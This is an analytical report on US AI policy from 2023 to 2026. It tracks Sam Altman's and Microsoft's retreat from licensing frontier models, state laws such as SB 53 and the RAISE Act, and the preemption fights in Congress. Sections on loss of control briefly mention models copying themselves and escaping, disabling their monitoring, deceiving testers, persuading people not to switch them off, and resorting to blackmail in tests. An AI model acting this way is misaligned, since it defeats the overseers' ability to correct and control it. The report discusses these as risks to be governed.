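On 10 September 2025, Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, the sandbox bill he had promised at the hearing. It would let AI companies apply to the White House science office for waivers from federal regulations, for two years at a time and up to ten years in total. He had promised in May that the bill would also restrain the states, but it dealt with federal rules and left state AI laws in place. *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025) reports that Cruz said that September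 that the moratorium was "not at all dead".

### What could an executive order do?

Republicans tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill in November 2025, but that failed too. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days. States with such laws would lose access to some federal broadband money. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Communications Commission were to look for grounds on which existing federal law might override state laws.

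An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that the president had no authority to do so, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said much the same. The order could pressure states through lawsuits and funding, but a court or Congress would have to overturn the laws themselves.

The agencies moved slowly. The Justice Department created its task force on 9 January 2026 and was the only agency to meet the order's March deadline, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). In July the FTC asked for public comment on a proposed statement that federal law impliedly preempts laws like Colorado's to the extent they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme.

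By then Colorado had changed its law. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had both sued over the original, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that he signed it before any court had ruled. The lawsuits may have sped up the change, but Polis had expressed doubts about the original law well before the order, and legislators had already delayed it once.

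### The frontier laws that states passed anyway

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, less than three months after the Senate vote. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, with the strictest requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Developers must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and may not retaliate against employees who report serious dangers.

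The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user and thereby causing mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. California therefore requires companies to plan for loss of control, but a developer that publishes its plan and its report can release a model without any official's approval.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. An earlier version would have forbidden developers to release models that posed an "unreasonable" risk of deadly or costly incidents. Developers would have judged that risk themselves, and the state could have gone to court afterwards, so even this version did not require prior approval. The final law closely follows California's but sets a shorter deadline, 72 hours, for reporting safety incidents.

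Illinois followed with SB 315. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, listed the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as ones her federal proposal would "federalize". That proposal covers disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which suggests that Illinois's law resembles the other two and is not a licensing scheme.

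OpenAI did not treat these laws as disastrous. In an August 2025 letter to California Governor Gavin Newsom, it asked the state to treat companies as compliant with its requirements if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the European Union's code of practice. When New York enacted the RAISE Act, OpenAI expressed support but continued to call for federal legislation. This is consistent with what Altman told Lummis, since a company can accept two similar disclosure laws and still prefer a single one. But it makes his warning look overstated, at least for frontier models, where California and New York ended up with similar rules. Microsoft's most detailed complaint about differing state laws in the hearing record was Smith's answer on privacy, and he wanted a federal law to replace them.

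### The position in Congress at the end of 2026

By 2026, supporters of preemption were offering federal rules in exchange. On 20 March the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws it considered too burdensome, in a framework that also covered child safety and electricity costs. On 4 June Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page draft that would stop states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. States could still regulate how people use them.

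In return, the largest developers would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed independent auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft's definition of catastrophic risk includes harmful autonomous action by a model "without meaningful human oversight". Developers would have to disclose their risk assessments before releasing a model but would not need the government's consent. The draft offered much more than the 2025 moratorium, but its requirements were also considerably heavier than anything Cruz had called light touch.

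The two representatives put the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on frontier developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought the House might vote on a combined package in December.

Then Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that changed the bill to "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum and states may go further. California could still set stricter rules, so developers would not get the single framework that Altman requested. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* on 1 December that Trahan might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The bill would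 still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

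## How does this compare with what Altman and Microsoft asked for in 2023?

In May 2023, Altman asked the Senate to create a federal agency that would license the most capable AI models and could revoke those licenses, including OpenAI's. By 2025 he no longer wanted developers to need the government's permission, and Microsoft had moved in the same direction.

Altman testified on 16 May 2023 to the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who often criticises the industry. The official record is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, described it as the first in a series intended to write the rules of AI. Several senators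 regretted not having regulated social media. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

### The licence Altman proposed

Altman gave his fullest answer to John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, who asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make as king or queen for a day. Kennedy told them to assume that Congress might regulate AI badly because it did not understand it. They were also to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology to kill everyone. Altman proposed:

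1. A new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, enforce safety standards, and be able to take the licence away.
2. Safety standards built around tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape. A model would have to pass specific tests before anyone could deploy it.
3. Independent audits, in which outside experts would say whether a model met the standards.

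This plan would require prior approval at two stages. A developer would need a permit to work above the threshold, and each model would then have to pass its tests. Altman also told Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, that the important things were audits and safety standards "that a model needs to pass before training". Under that version, the rules would apply months before the company had anything to release.

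Altman was a little more cautious in his opening statement, where he said the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing the most capable models. He was more direct when Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI to nuclear power plants, which can't be built without a licence. Altman said OpenAI had been calling for licensing and would be enthusiastic about an agency. Graham asked whether the agency should be able to put a company out of business by withdrawing its licence, and Altman said it clearly should.

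Altman meant the licence for future models. When Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, said she couldn't imagine a scheme that covered such a vast technology, he replied that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". He wanted it as AI moved towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he said might take a long time. GPT-4, OpenAI's latest model at the time, would presumably have stayed on the market without a licence.

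Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked where to draw the line for requiring a licence. Altman said the easiest measure would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model. Legislators would have to keep adjusting the threshold as developers find more efficient methods, because a fixed one would miss a model that reached the same capability with a tenth of the computing power. Altman therefore preferred to define the line by what a model can do. His examples were a model that could help create novel biological agents and one that could persuade or manipulate people.

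The example of persuasion is hard to reconcile with what Altman had told Hirono. Earlier in the hearing, he had said that models' ability to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, with an election coming the next year. According to the title of a paper Marcus had cited, which was not yet peer reviewed, opinionated language models change users' views. Taken literally, a persuasion threshold might have covered models that people were already using. Altman had asked to send Ossoff a considered list later and was only "opining", so it would be unfair to hold him to his wording. Still, he had not settled how far above GPT-4 licensing would begin.

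He was clearer that it should not slow down start-ups, independent researchers or open-source projects, whose developers publish their models for others to use and change. He told Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, that "the regulatory pressure should be on us" and on Google and the few other leading companies. He did not propose exempting smaller developers from every rule, because a smaller model can still cause great harm.

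A licensing scheme can also protect the companies that already have licences. Marcus warned of regulatory capture, in which the rules achieve little except to keep out small competitors who can't afford to follow them. Hawley thought federal agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. Altman's threshold answers part of this objection, since a start-up below it would need no licence. It helps less when a start-up wants to cross the threshold and needs a licence its established rivals already have.

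Altman asked for more regulation than Montgomery, the other company witness. She opposed a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate high-risk uses of AI instead of the technology itself, though she acknowledged that some tools might need a licence. Altman's proposal was closer to that of Marcus, who wanted a safety review before widespread deployment, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration's, and an agency that could recall products.

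### The two hearings item by item

Altman had changed his position on most of these points by May 2025, as the Senate Commerce Committee's record shows. In the table, "not raised" means he did not mention an idea in his prepared statement or opening remarks.

| Item | Altman in 2023 | Altman in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on release | A federal agency licenses the developer, and each model has to pass tests first | The developer; a government prior-approval process would be "disastrous" | Reversed |
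| Which models the rules cover | Models above a threshold of capability or computing power, sparing smaller firms and open source | Rules should depend on risk; no threshold suggested | Weakened |
| Who writes the standards | Government, in binding form | Industry works them out and a government body may then adopt them | Weakened |
| Who audits | Independent experts, as a legal requirement | OpenAI tests its own models and works voluntarily with a federal institute | Weakened |
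| Role of other countries | They join in safety standards that the United States leads | They buy, build on and invest in American AI | Shared safety standards not raised |
| Danger named first | The risks of increasingly powerful models | Unspecified "new risk areas", followed by the prospect of authoritarian AI prevailing | Weakened |
| Cost of slowing American companies | China or someone else makes faster progress | The same, as a main theme | Unchanged |

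Altman's position on standards changed less between 2023 and 2025 than one much-quoted exchange suggests. In 2025, Cantwell asked all four witnesses whether the country needed NIST, the federal standards agency, to set standards. Su, Intrator and Smith said yes. "I do not think we need it," Altman said. "It can be helpful." But Cantwell mainly had shared technical protocols in mind, which have little to do with whether a model is safe to release. And in 2023 Altman had wanted to build on standards that OpenAI had developed for GPT-4, so he already expected the industry to do much of the drafting. The more important change is that in 2025 he no longer proposed that the law keep models off the market if they failed to meet the standards.

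In 2025 Altman still supported regulating AI according to risk, but he was less specific about which models to cover. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat and the only senator who attended both hearings, asked him whether a risk-based approach was the best way to place guardrails on AI, and he said it made a lot of sense. She was describing a bill for the riskiest applications outside defence, so his answer was closer to Montgomery's position in 2023 than to the capability threshold he had proposed then. A rule about applications depends on how people use a model, while a capability threshold can cover a dangerous model before anyone uses it.

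Altman's view of open source had also shifted. In 2023 he wanted to protect open-source developers whose models fell below the licensing threshold. In his 2025 statement he wrote that OpenAI wanted to "open source very capable models". A revocable licence works poorly for such models, because an agency can withdraw the developer's permit but cannot retrieve the copies people have downloaded.

Altman's position on legally required testing changed more than OpenAI's own testing did. In 2023 he told the senators that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4 before releasing it, and that it used outside experts for reviews and audits. He wanted Congress to require something similar of every developer above the threshold. In 2025 he wrote that the company "red-team[s] relentlessly", meaning that testers try to make its models misbehave, but he did not ask Congress to require it.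 Without a requirement, a company can shorten its tests and a competitor can skip them, even though voluntary tests can be just as thorough as compulsory ones.

Altman wanted different things from other countries at the two hearings. In 2023 he cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as a precedent for global rules on AI. He admitted that the idea sounded naive, but thought it workable because the United States had power over the leading companies and the supply of chips was limited. In 2025 he wanted other countries to use American models and be "in our orbit". He still saw American technology as a source of influence abroad, but he said nothing in his statement about using that influence to enforce safety standards.

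As the bottom row shows, Altman was already raising competition with China in 2023. When Welch asked him that year about the perils of an agency, the first he named was slowing American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". He thought then that the country could accept licensing and stay ahead, but at the 2025 hearing he treated the same danger as a reason to reject prior approval.

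### Brad Smith's change

Coverage of the 2025 hearing has centred on Altman, whom Lima-Strong gave as the example of the industry's shift, but Smith had also changed his position. Microsoft supported licensing for developers of highly capable models in the governance blueprint it published in May 2023, the same month Altman testified. Smith supported licensing again when he testified to the Senate that September. At the 2025 hearing, he warned against pre-approval requirements, and he did not ask for a licensing scheme in his prepared statement.

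Smith reversed his position on who decides whether a model can be released. He no longer proposed licensing for highly capable models, and he proposed no other rule based on what a model can do. On standards, he still favoured a government role more than Altman did. He told Cantwell that NIST is where standards "go to be adopted" but not necessarily where people first create them, and that the country would need to adopt industry standards and persuade the rest of the world to accept them.

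Smith's 2025 statement discussed other countries mostly in terms of exports. He also argued that customers abroad would use American AI only if they could trust it, and that companies therefore had a responsibility to develop it carefully. That gives Microsoft a commercial reason to be careful, but it is a weaker safeguard than a licence, because customers can punish a company only for the failures they find out about, and usually only after those failures have happened.

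The pre-release reviews that Smith suggested in answer to Cruz's closing question make the comparison with 2023 less clear. If officials could block a model after reviewing it, he was asking for much the same thing he had warned against. If they could only comment, he had replaced a licence with something considerably weaker, though still more than Altman or Cruz wanted. The second reading fits the rest of his testimony better. On that reading, he had moved some way from his 2023 position but still gave government a clearer role before release than Altman did.

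### Is "reversal" the right word?

People who think Altman's positions are compatible can point out that he never asked for the government to approve every AI product. In 2023 he proposed licensing only a few companies building models well beyond GPT-4. At the same hearing he opposed other restrictions, including the six-month pause on training more powerful models that Marcus and thousands of others had called for in an open letter. Fortune (2023) reported at the time that Altman and other technology leaders welcomed some oversight but cautioned against rules they saw as too heavy-handed. His optimism also predates 2025. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) begins with the "tremendous possibilities" that safe and beneficial AI offers humanity.

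On this view, Altman could consistently want a certificate for the companies nearest to AGI and still reject prior approval of every release as disastrous, as he did in 2025. An airline that holds a certificate doesn't ask for permission before each flight. If a developer improved its model every month and officials took three months to approve each version, the developer would always be selling an old model, and the public would gain little from a full review of every small change. Altman also told the 2025 committee that there would "of course" be rules and that AI needed some guardrails, and, in Lima-Strong's account, he called for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

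The comparison with airlines does not fit what Altman told Kennedy. He wanted the agency to license developers, but he also wanted each model to pass specific tests before deployment. Each model, at least above the threshold, would therefore need its own approval. The requirement could exempt minor updates and still cover major new models, which are the ones he had been worried about.

Altman's forecasts make the positions still harder to reconcile. In 2023 he tied licensing to the approach of AGI and wasn't sure how long AGI would take. In his 2025 statement he wrote that OpenAI was now confident of reaching it before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. He added that computers used to take 20 years to beat humans at a typical benchmark test and now took one or two. If he was right, the models he had wanted to license were less than four years away. Congress would need time to pass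 a law, and the new agency to hire people who could test the models, so a supporter of licensing had more reason to ask for it in 2025 than in 2023.

Altman wrote in his prepared statement that AGI would not reach its full potential unless it was safe, and that its capabilities would create new risks. He could have proposed a narrow licence alongside his forecast, but he did not ask for a licence, a capability threshold or compulsory tests. He may still have favoured a licence for the most extreme models and seen no point in raising it with Cruz. In that case his private view would be consistent, but the position he put to the Senate would still have changed.

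Altman reversed his position on the central proposal. In 2023 he wanted the government to be able to stop a company from releasing a highly capable model, and in 2025 he opposed giving it that power. Two years of experience may have given him good reasons to change his mind. His overall view of regulation changed less. He had always wanted to spare small developers and keep the United States ahead of China, and he still accepted that AI needed some rules. Smith also reversed himself on licensing, but less completely, because he supported federal pre-release reviews.

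## How much did the executives say about losing control of AI?

The executives said very little about losing control of AI. None of the four warned the senators in May 2025 that AI systems might act outside human direction and resist correction. Altman came close to the subject once, when a senator asked him about it. He had said more in 2023, but less than people tend to remember.

### What came up in May 2025

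Near the end of the hearing, Senator Fetterman told Altman that some people were worried about AI and asked, "what about the singularity?" The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI systems improve themselves so quickly that people can no longer predict them or keep up. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's record, Altman replied that he was "incredibly excited" but also cautious, and that he felt "small next to it". He didn't think anyone fully understood where the technology was going. He said that when AI tools start helping to create the next generation of tools, some people call that the singularity and others the take-off, and that people had to approach it "with humility and some caution".

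Researchers who worry about loss of control often start from the same process, in which AI systems do most of the work of designing their successors. The people supervising them then have less time to notice a fault and may not understand the new design. Altman described the process but didn't say what could go wrong, what the caution should consist of, or whether Congress had any part in it. Fetterman didn't ask him, and instead compared the witnesses to Edison and returned the floor to the chairman.

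The other references came from senators, and no witness took them up. Sheehy joked that he slept better, "worried about Terminator and Skynet", knowing that these executives were behind the wheel. (Skynet is the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.) He then turned to what they needed from the government. Blunt Rochester wanted to make sure that technology "does not take over the human", but her question to Altman was about OpenAI's corporate structure. Klobuchar quoted the columnist David Brooks, who found it "literally unknowable" whether AI was leading to heaven or hell. The dangers she then named were scams and people who wanted to do harm. Cruz answered with an old law professor's joke that hell has nothing but law.

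When Altman warned Senator Kim about models trained on untrusted equipment, he also raised the possibility of behaviour that nobody could foresee, asking, "Who knows what it is going to do?" Developers do not write out a large model's behaviour line by line, so the question also applies, though less strongly, to models that American companies train on their own equipment, but neither man raised this.

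Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and takes seriously the risk that it could cause human extinction, complained that the hearing contained "almost zero" mention of catastrophic risk. He was nearly right. The words "existential", "catastrophic" and "extinction" do not appear in the spoken testimony or in the four prepared statements. Fetterman and Altman each used the word "singularity" once. The senators and witnesses talked about China and the race throughout.

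Word counts are a crude test, though. A search for "existential" or "catastrophic" would miss Altman's reply to Fetterman and Smith's remark about pandemics and nuclear weapons, which was the plainest reference to a catastrophe in the hearing. The witnesses made one clear mention of a risk of mass death and one vague mention of systems that people might not understand, which together took perhaps two minutes of a hearing that lasted more than three hours. None of the three key moments that Lima-Strong picked out the next day concerned a danger from AI itself.

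### Misuse, job loss and unreliable products

The witnesses said considerably more about other dangers, which can be mistaken for warnings about losing control of AI. Smith's remark, for instance, was about customers who would deliberately misuse a model. A company can reduce that risk by vetting its customers and training the model to refuse harmful requests, but vetting does not help if the model misbehaves for a legitimate customer or for the company that built it.

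Sheehy said the scariest thing about AI was that a non-state group could win the race and "wield more power than anyone else". This is a serious worry, but it is about who would control the AI, and it assumes that somebody would. In reply, Altman talked mainly about Stargate, energy permits and skilled researchers.

When Senator Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, asked about cybersecurity, Smith called AI both "an offensive weapon and a defensive shield". He said Microsoft had used it to intercept attacks on Ukraine faster than a human could detect them. This is a good use of the technology, but it is also an example of people letting a machine act before they can check its decision. They will do this more often as the machines get faster and better. Smith did not discuss how Microsoft kept such systems in check, and Moran did not ask.

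Altman told Klobuchar that it would be impossible to stop people from generating deepfakes, because many open models "floating around" would be able to make them. He wanted limits on mass distribution and a public that had learned to be suspicious. That is a sensible response to fake videos, which people can learn to doubt, but it would be a poor response to an open model that could help someone make a weapon, because public awareness does little to stop a weapon from working.

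Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, recalled Altman telling him the year before that AI could eliminate more than 70 percent of jobs. Altman did not dispute the figure. He said this technological revolution might differ from earlier ones in its speed, and that nobody knew how fast it would go. He proposed "iterative deployment", in which OpenAI releases tools early and often so that people have time to adapt. OpenAI also defends this policy as a way to find safety problems while models are still fairly weak. The policy can catch loss-of-control problems early only if weak models fail in the same ways as strong ones. Testing a model that cannot deceive its testers will not reveal what a more capable one might do.

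Smith asked in his opening remarks whether the industry was trying to build machines that were better than people or machines that would help people become better. He said it was "emphatically" the second, which was no doubt a sincere statement of intention. But in his prepared statement for the same hearing, Altman measured progress partly by how soon computers beat humans at each new test.

When the executives talked about safety in general, they mostly meant reliable products. Senator Schatz asked Altman whether self-regulation was sufficient, and Altman said no, some policy was good. He added that people want products that are generally safe, and that they don't think about testing an aeroplane themselves when they board it. Altman had just called prior approval for AI disastrous, but air passengers can feel safe partly because regulators must certify an aircraft design before airlines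 may use it.

John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked whether voluntary evaluations by qualified outsiders could help validate the companies' own tests. Altman called external testers "a critical part" of OpenAI's process and admitted that the company's safety record was not perfect. He thought the process was leading to models "that the public generally thinks are safe". Hundreds of millions of people see chatbots' answers, so public opinion is a decent guide to whether those answers are bad, but it gives a developer very little information about how a model would behave if it had the chance to disable its own monitoring.

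Smith told Hickenlooper that before a release, OpenAI runs its own checks on the model and then meets with Microsoft in a joint Deployment Safety Board, where they "decide together whether something is safe to deploy". A second board at Microsoft reviews the application built on the model. The companies therefore ran their own form of prior approval. Smith did not say what the boards test for or whether they had ever refused a release.

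### Three sentences on safety

Altman's forecast about AGI makes his silence harder to understand. In 2016 his co-founder Greg Brockman said at Cruz's first hearing on AI that AGI was probably between 10 and 100 years away. In 2025 Altman predicted that it would arrive before the end of President Trump's term, which is close to the early end of that range.

The forecast alone does not imply that people will lose control by 2029. Altman called AGI "a weakly defined term" and used it for a system that works at human level in many fields. Such a system could be very useful without being able to outwit the people running it. But he also expected AGI to be "the most powerful tool ever created", and he predicted agents that would help run a business in 2025 and useful robots in 2027. Both developments let software do more without a person approving every action.

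He discussed safety in three sentences, which made up 42 words of a statement of more than a thousand. He mentioned "new risk areas" but did not name any. The words "safety" and "control" do not appear in the statement.

In his next sentence, Altman predicted that the good would outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude", which means at least a hundredfold. He did not explain how he had compared them. Even if he was right about the most likely outcome, a small chance of an irreversible disaster needs separate attention, because later benefits cannot make up for it. The only threat to this future that he named was the victory of an authoritarian version of AI.

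The senators did not hear even these three sentences, because Altman set aside his prepared remarks.

### What the written answers add

The senators' written questions were more pointed than their spoken ones. Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, reminded Altman that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman in general intelligence. Wicker asked how to prevent that, whether to ban it, and what OpenAI was doing about it in its own systems.

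Superhuman persuasion is closely related to control, because people can correct an AI system only if they can judge it independently, and a system that could persuade anyone of anything could talk them out of switching it off. Altman replied that OpenAI's tools support free expression and have robust guardrails, and that the company designs its models not to "have an agenda". The goal of an AI assistant, he wrote, "is to assist humanity, not to shape it". In 2023 he had volunteered persuasion as one of his greatest concerns, but in this reply he did not say whether he still expected superhuman persuasion or whether Congress should ban it.

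Altman was more forthcoming about oversight within OpenAI. Schatz asked whether the board's core responsibilities included making sure OpenAI tested its models thoroughly. Altman described the board's Safety and Security Committee, formed in 2024, which hears about safety evaluations and "exercises oversight over major model releases". OpenAI had announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release, a power Altman didn't mention.

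Schatz also asked about two sets of voluntary promises. Altman's only answer about OpenAI's promises to the Biden administration was that the company "continues to prioritize" safe, secure and transparent development. He was much clearer about the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading developers made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, writing that OpenAI "remains committed to fulfilling" them. Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets thresholds for severe risk and promises not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below them. Altman had told Cruz that a government approval process would be disastrous, but he confirmed in the same official record that OpenAI had promised to stop under some conditions, with OpenAI itself deciding when they applied.

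Altman told Cantwell that he hoped NIST would advance the science of evaluating models as they became more capable. He also thought it could harmonise different countries' rules on managing the risks of frontier systems, which he said would "help American products get to new markets". He twice referred senators to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tests for severe risks. He did not discuss a model that acts against the wishes of the people running it in any of his answers.

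Lisa Su's answers on risk were brief. When Schatz asked her to name the greatest national-security threat from China's use of AI, she replied that AMD was "not in a position to identify or prioritize" such threats. She told Senator Rosen that it was dangerous to concentrate risk, capability or decision-making power in a few companies. She proposed open technical systems as the remedy, an approach AMD already favours.

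### How much was there to retreat from?

In 2023, it took two attempts to get Altman to give his best-known warning. Senator Blumenthal read him a line he had written in 2015, which called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. Altman answered on jobs, the easier subject, saying he expected a significant impact but thought there would be better jobs afterwards. He also asked the senators to think of GPT-4 as a tool, not a creature, and one that people had a great deal of control over.

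Gary Marcus, who was testifying beside him, objected. He said he did not think Altman's worst fear was about employment, and pointed out that Altman had never told the senators what it was. Blumenthal invited Altman to reply, and Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world, which could happen in many different ways. He added, in the sentence that people quote, that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong."

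That was franker than anything he said in 2025, but it could refer to a wave of disinformation as well as to a machine that nobody can stop. At the 2023 hearing, he specifically mentioned loss of control only once, when he proposed to Senator Kennedy a test for whether models can copy themselves and escape. None of the senators pursued it. Over the whole hearing, senators and witnesses said a good deal about elections, copyright, children and jobs, and very little about machines escaping human control.

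Altman was also blunter elsewhere in 2023. Two weeks after he testified, he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. The statement put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He had not used the word "extinction" when Blumenthal asked him about the continued existence of humanity.

Altman had earlier said fairly little to the Senate about losing control of AI. In 2025 he left out one specific example and the admission that his own industry might do great harm. The second omission is more revealing, because the fears he did admit to were about regulation. He told Schatz he had become "more afraid" that policy could go too far, and told Cruz he was nervous about officials setting standards too early.

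Smith arguably had more to give up, because Microsoft's blueprint of May 2023 had called not only for licensing but also for "safety brakes" on AI systems that run critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid. The blueprint compared them to the emergency brakes in lifts and school buses. A law requiring them would ensure that people could take back control if a system went wrong, and neither company offered a more direct response to loss of control that year. In 2025 Smith talked at length about electricity grids, but only about getting more power from them for data centres. He did not mention safety brakes in his prepared statement or at the hearing.

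### What the companies said elsewhere in 2025

The companies were still thinking about the subject. In February 2025 Microsoft published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it had promised at Seoul. The framework covers three kinds of dangerous capability. Two of them, help with weapons of mass destruction and help with cyberattacks, mainly concern misuse. The third is "advanced autonomy", a model's ability to complete expert-level tasks by itself, including AI research. Microsoft rates each model's risk from low to critical, and promises that if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk, it will pause development and deployment until it can.

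OpenAI issued a new version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April, just over three weeks before the hearing. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three capabilities that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each capability has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches "High" must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must have them during development.

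The section on self-improvement covers the process that Altman described to Fetterman. OpenAI worries that AI research could speed up so much that its methods of oversight no longer work, and it lists difficulty keeping humans in control of the system among the resulting risks. A model would reach the critical threshold if, for example, it could produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. OpenAI says it would then halt further development until it had worked out safeguards strict enough for that level. Altman could have told Fetterman this in a couple of sentences, and it would have shown that his company had a more definite idea of caution than his answer suggested.

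The new framework was not stricter in every respect. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list of capabilities it tracks, which makes Altman's evasive answer to Wicker a little easier to understand. It placed a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own among the "research categories", which it studies without setting thresholds that trigger safeguards. In 2023, Altman had given this ability as his example of something a model should have to pass a test on before release. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Although it said it would first check that the risk had changed and would announce the decision publicly, a race could still weaken the framework when it mattered most.

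Altman spoke more plainly on 22 July, about eleven weeks after the Senate hearing, at a Federal Reserve conference on bank capital in Washington. He described three ways AI could go badly wrong. The first was that someone hostile would get superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and use it before others could defend themselves. The second was loss of control, which he compared to the science-fiction film in which the machine won't let anyone turn it off. This worried him less than the first, but he thought it would be very serious if it happened.

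In the third, people come to rely on AI so heavily that it ends up running society by accident, without anyone attacking or any machine rebelling. He imagined a president who could not really understand ChatGPT's advice but could do no better than follow it. At the Senate hearing he had raised a milder form of this worry, telling Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, that people were relying on AI more and more for life advice and emotional support. He said he did not think this was all bad, but that it needed careful watching. To the bankers, he presented the same habit as a first step that could lead to humans no longer making the important decisions.

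Altman still believed in the warning enough to repeat it in public, and OpenAI and Microsoft had both written it into their rules for releasing models. His remarks to the bankers and both companies' rules were on the public record, so the companies did not hide their views from Congress, but senators had to look for them outside the hearing. A senator who relied on the hearing alone would not have learned that two of the four companies had written down conditions under which they would stop building AI.

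The subject of the hearing explains some of this, but Jack Clark discussed both China and loss of control in a single appearance. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, testified on 25 June to the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. He too wanted the United States to win, and he supported strict controls on chip exports, but he told the members that winning was not enough unless developers also got safety right. He expected extremely powerful systems within about 18 months. When Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked about countries losing control of advanced AI, he pointed to tests in which models had resorted to blackmail, and said nobody would want a system that occasionally did this to design its own successor.

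Clark had his own reasons to say so. Anthropic presents itself as the safety-minded company, and the export controls he favoured would not have hurt its sales as they could hurt AMD's. Tokuda also asked him a much more precise question than Fetterman asked Altman. Still, Clark and Altman both had a chance to discuss the risk at a hearing about beating China, and Clark used his to describe a specific way AI could go wrong.

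## Why did the position change between 2023 and 2025?

OpenAI stopped asking for licences well before it opposed them. Its last clear endorsement of licensing seems to date from mid-2023. In August 2024 it still wanted federal regulation of frontier models, but by March 2025 it wanted companies to work with the government on a "purely voluntary" basis. Two months later, Altman called prior approval "disastrous". Events in early 2025 can therefore explain at most the last part of the change.

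### From licences to voluntary cooperation

Six days after his 2023 testimony, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a broader plan, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought it conceivable that AI would surpass experts in most fields within ten years. Because of the possible existential risk, they wrote, "we can't just be reactive". Any project above a certain level of capability or computing power would probably have to answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Companies could start by following such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then enforce them. The three also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast frontier AI improves each year.

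OpenAI supported licensing at least twice more that year. On 12 June it sent a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency studying AI accountability. Search Engine Journal reported that the company thought registration and licensing might be necessary for future models with significant risks. In his written answers to the senators, Altman (2023) supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models.

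*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 20 June 2023) revealed that the company had asked European officials for lighter rules. Much of this lobbying took place in 2022. In June of that year, OpenAI employees told the European Commission they were worried that the EU's AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. In September, the company argued in a white paper that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not high-risk by itself. It also wanted developers to be able to make quick safety updates to a system without first going through a long official assessment. OpenAI therefore objected to one form of prior approval eight months before Altman proposed another to the Senate. The two positions were compatible, since GPT-3 was far weaker than the models he wanted the government to license, but the company was clearly worried about overregulation before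 2023.

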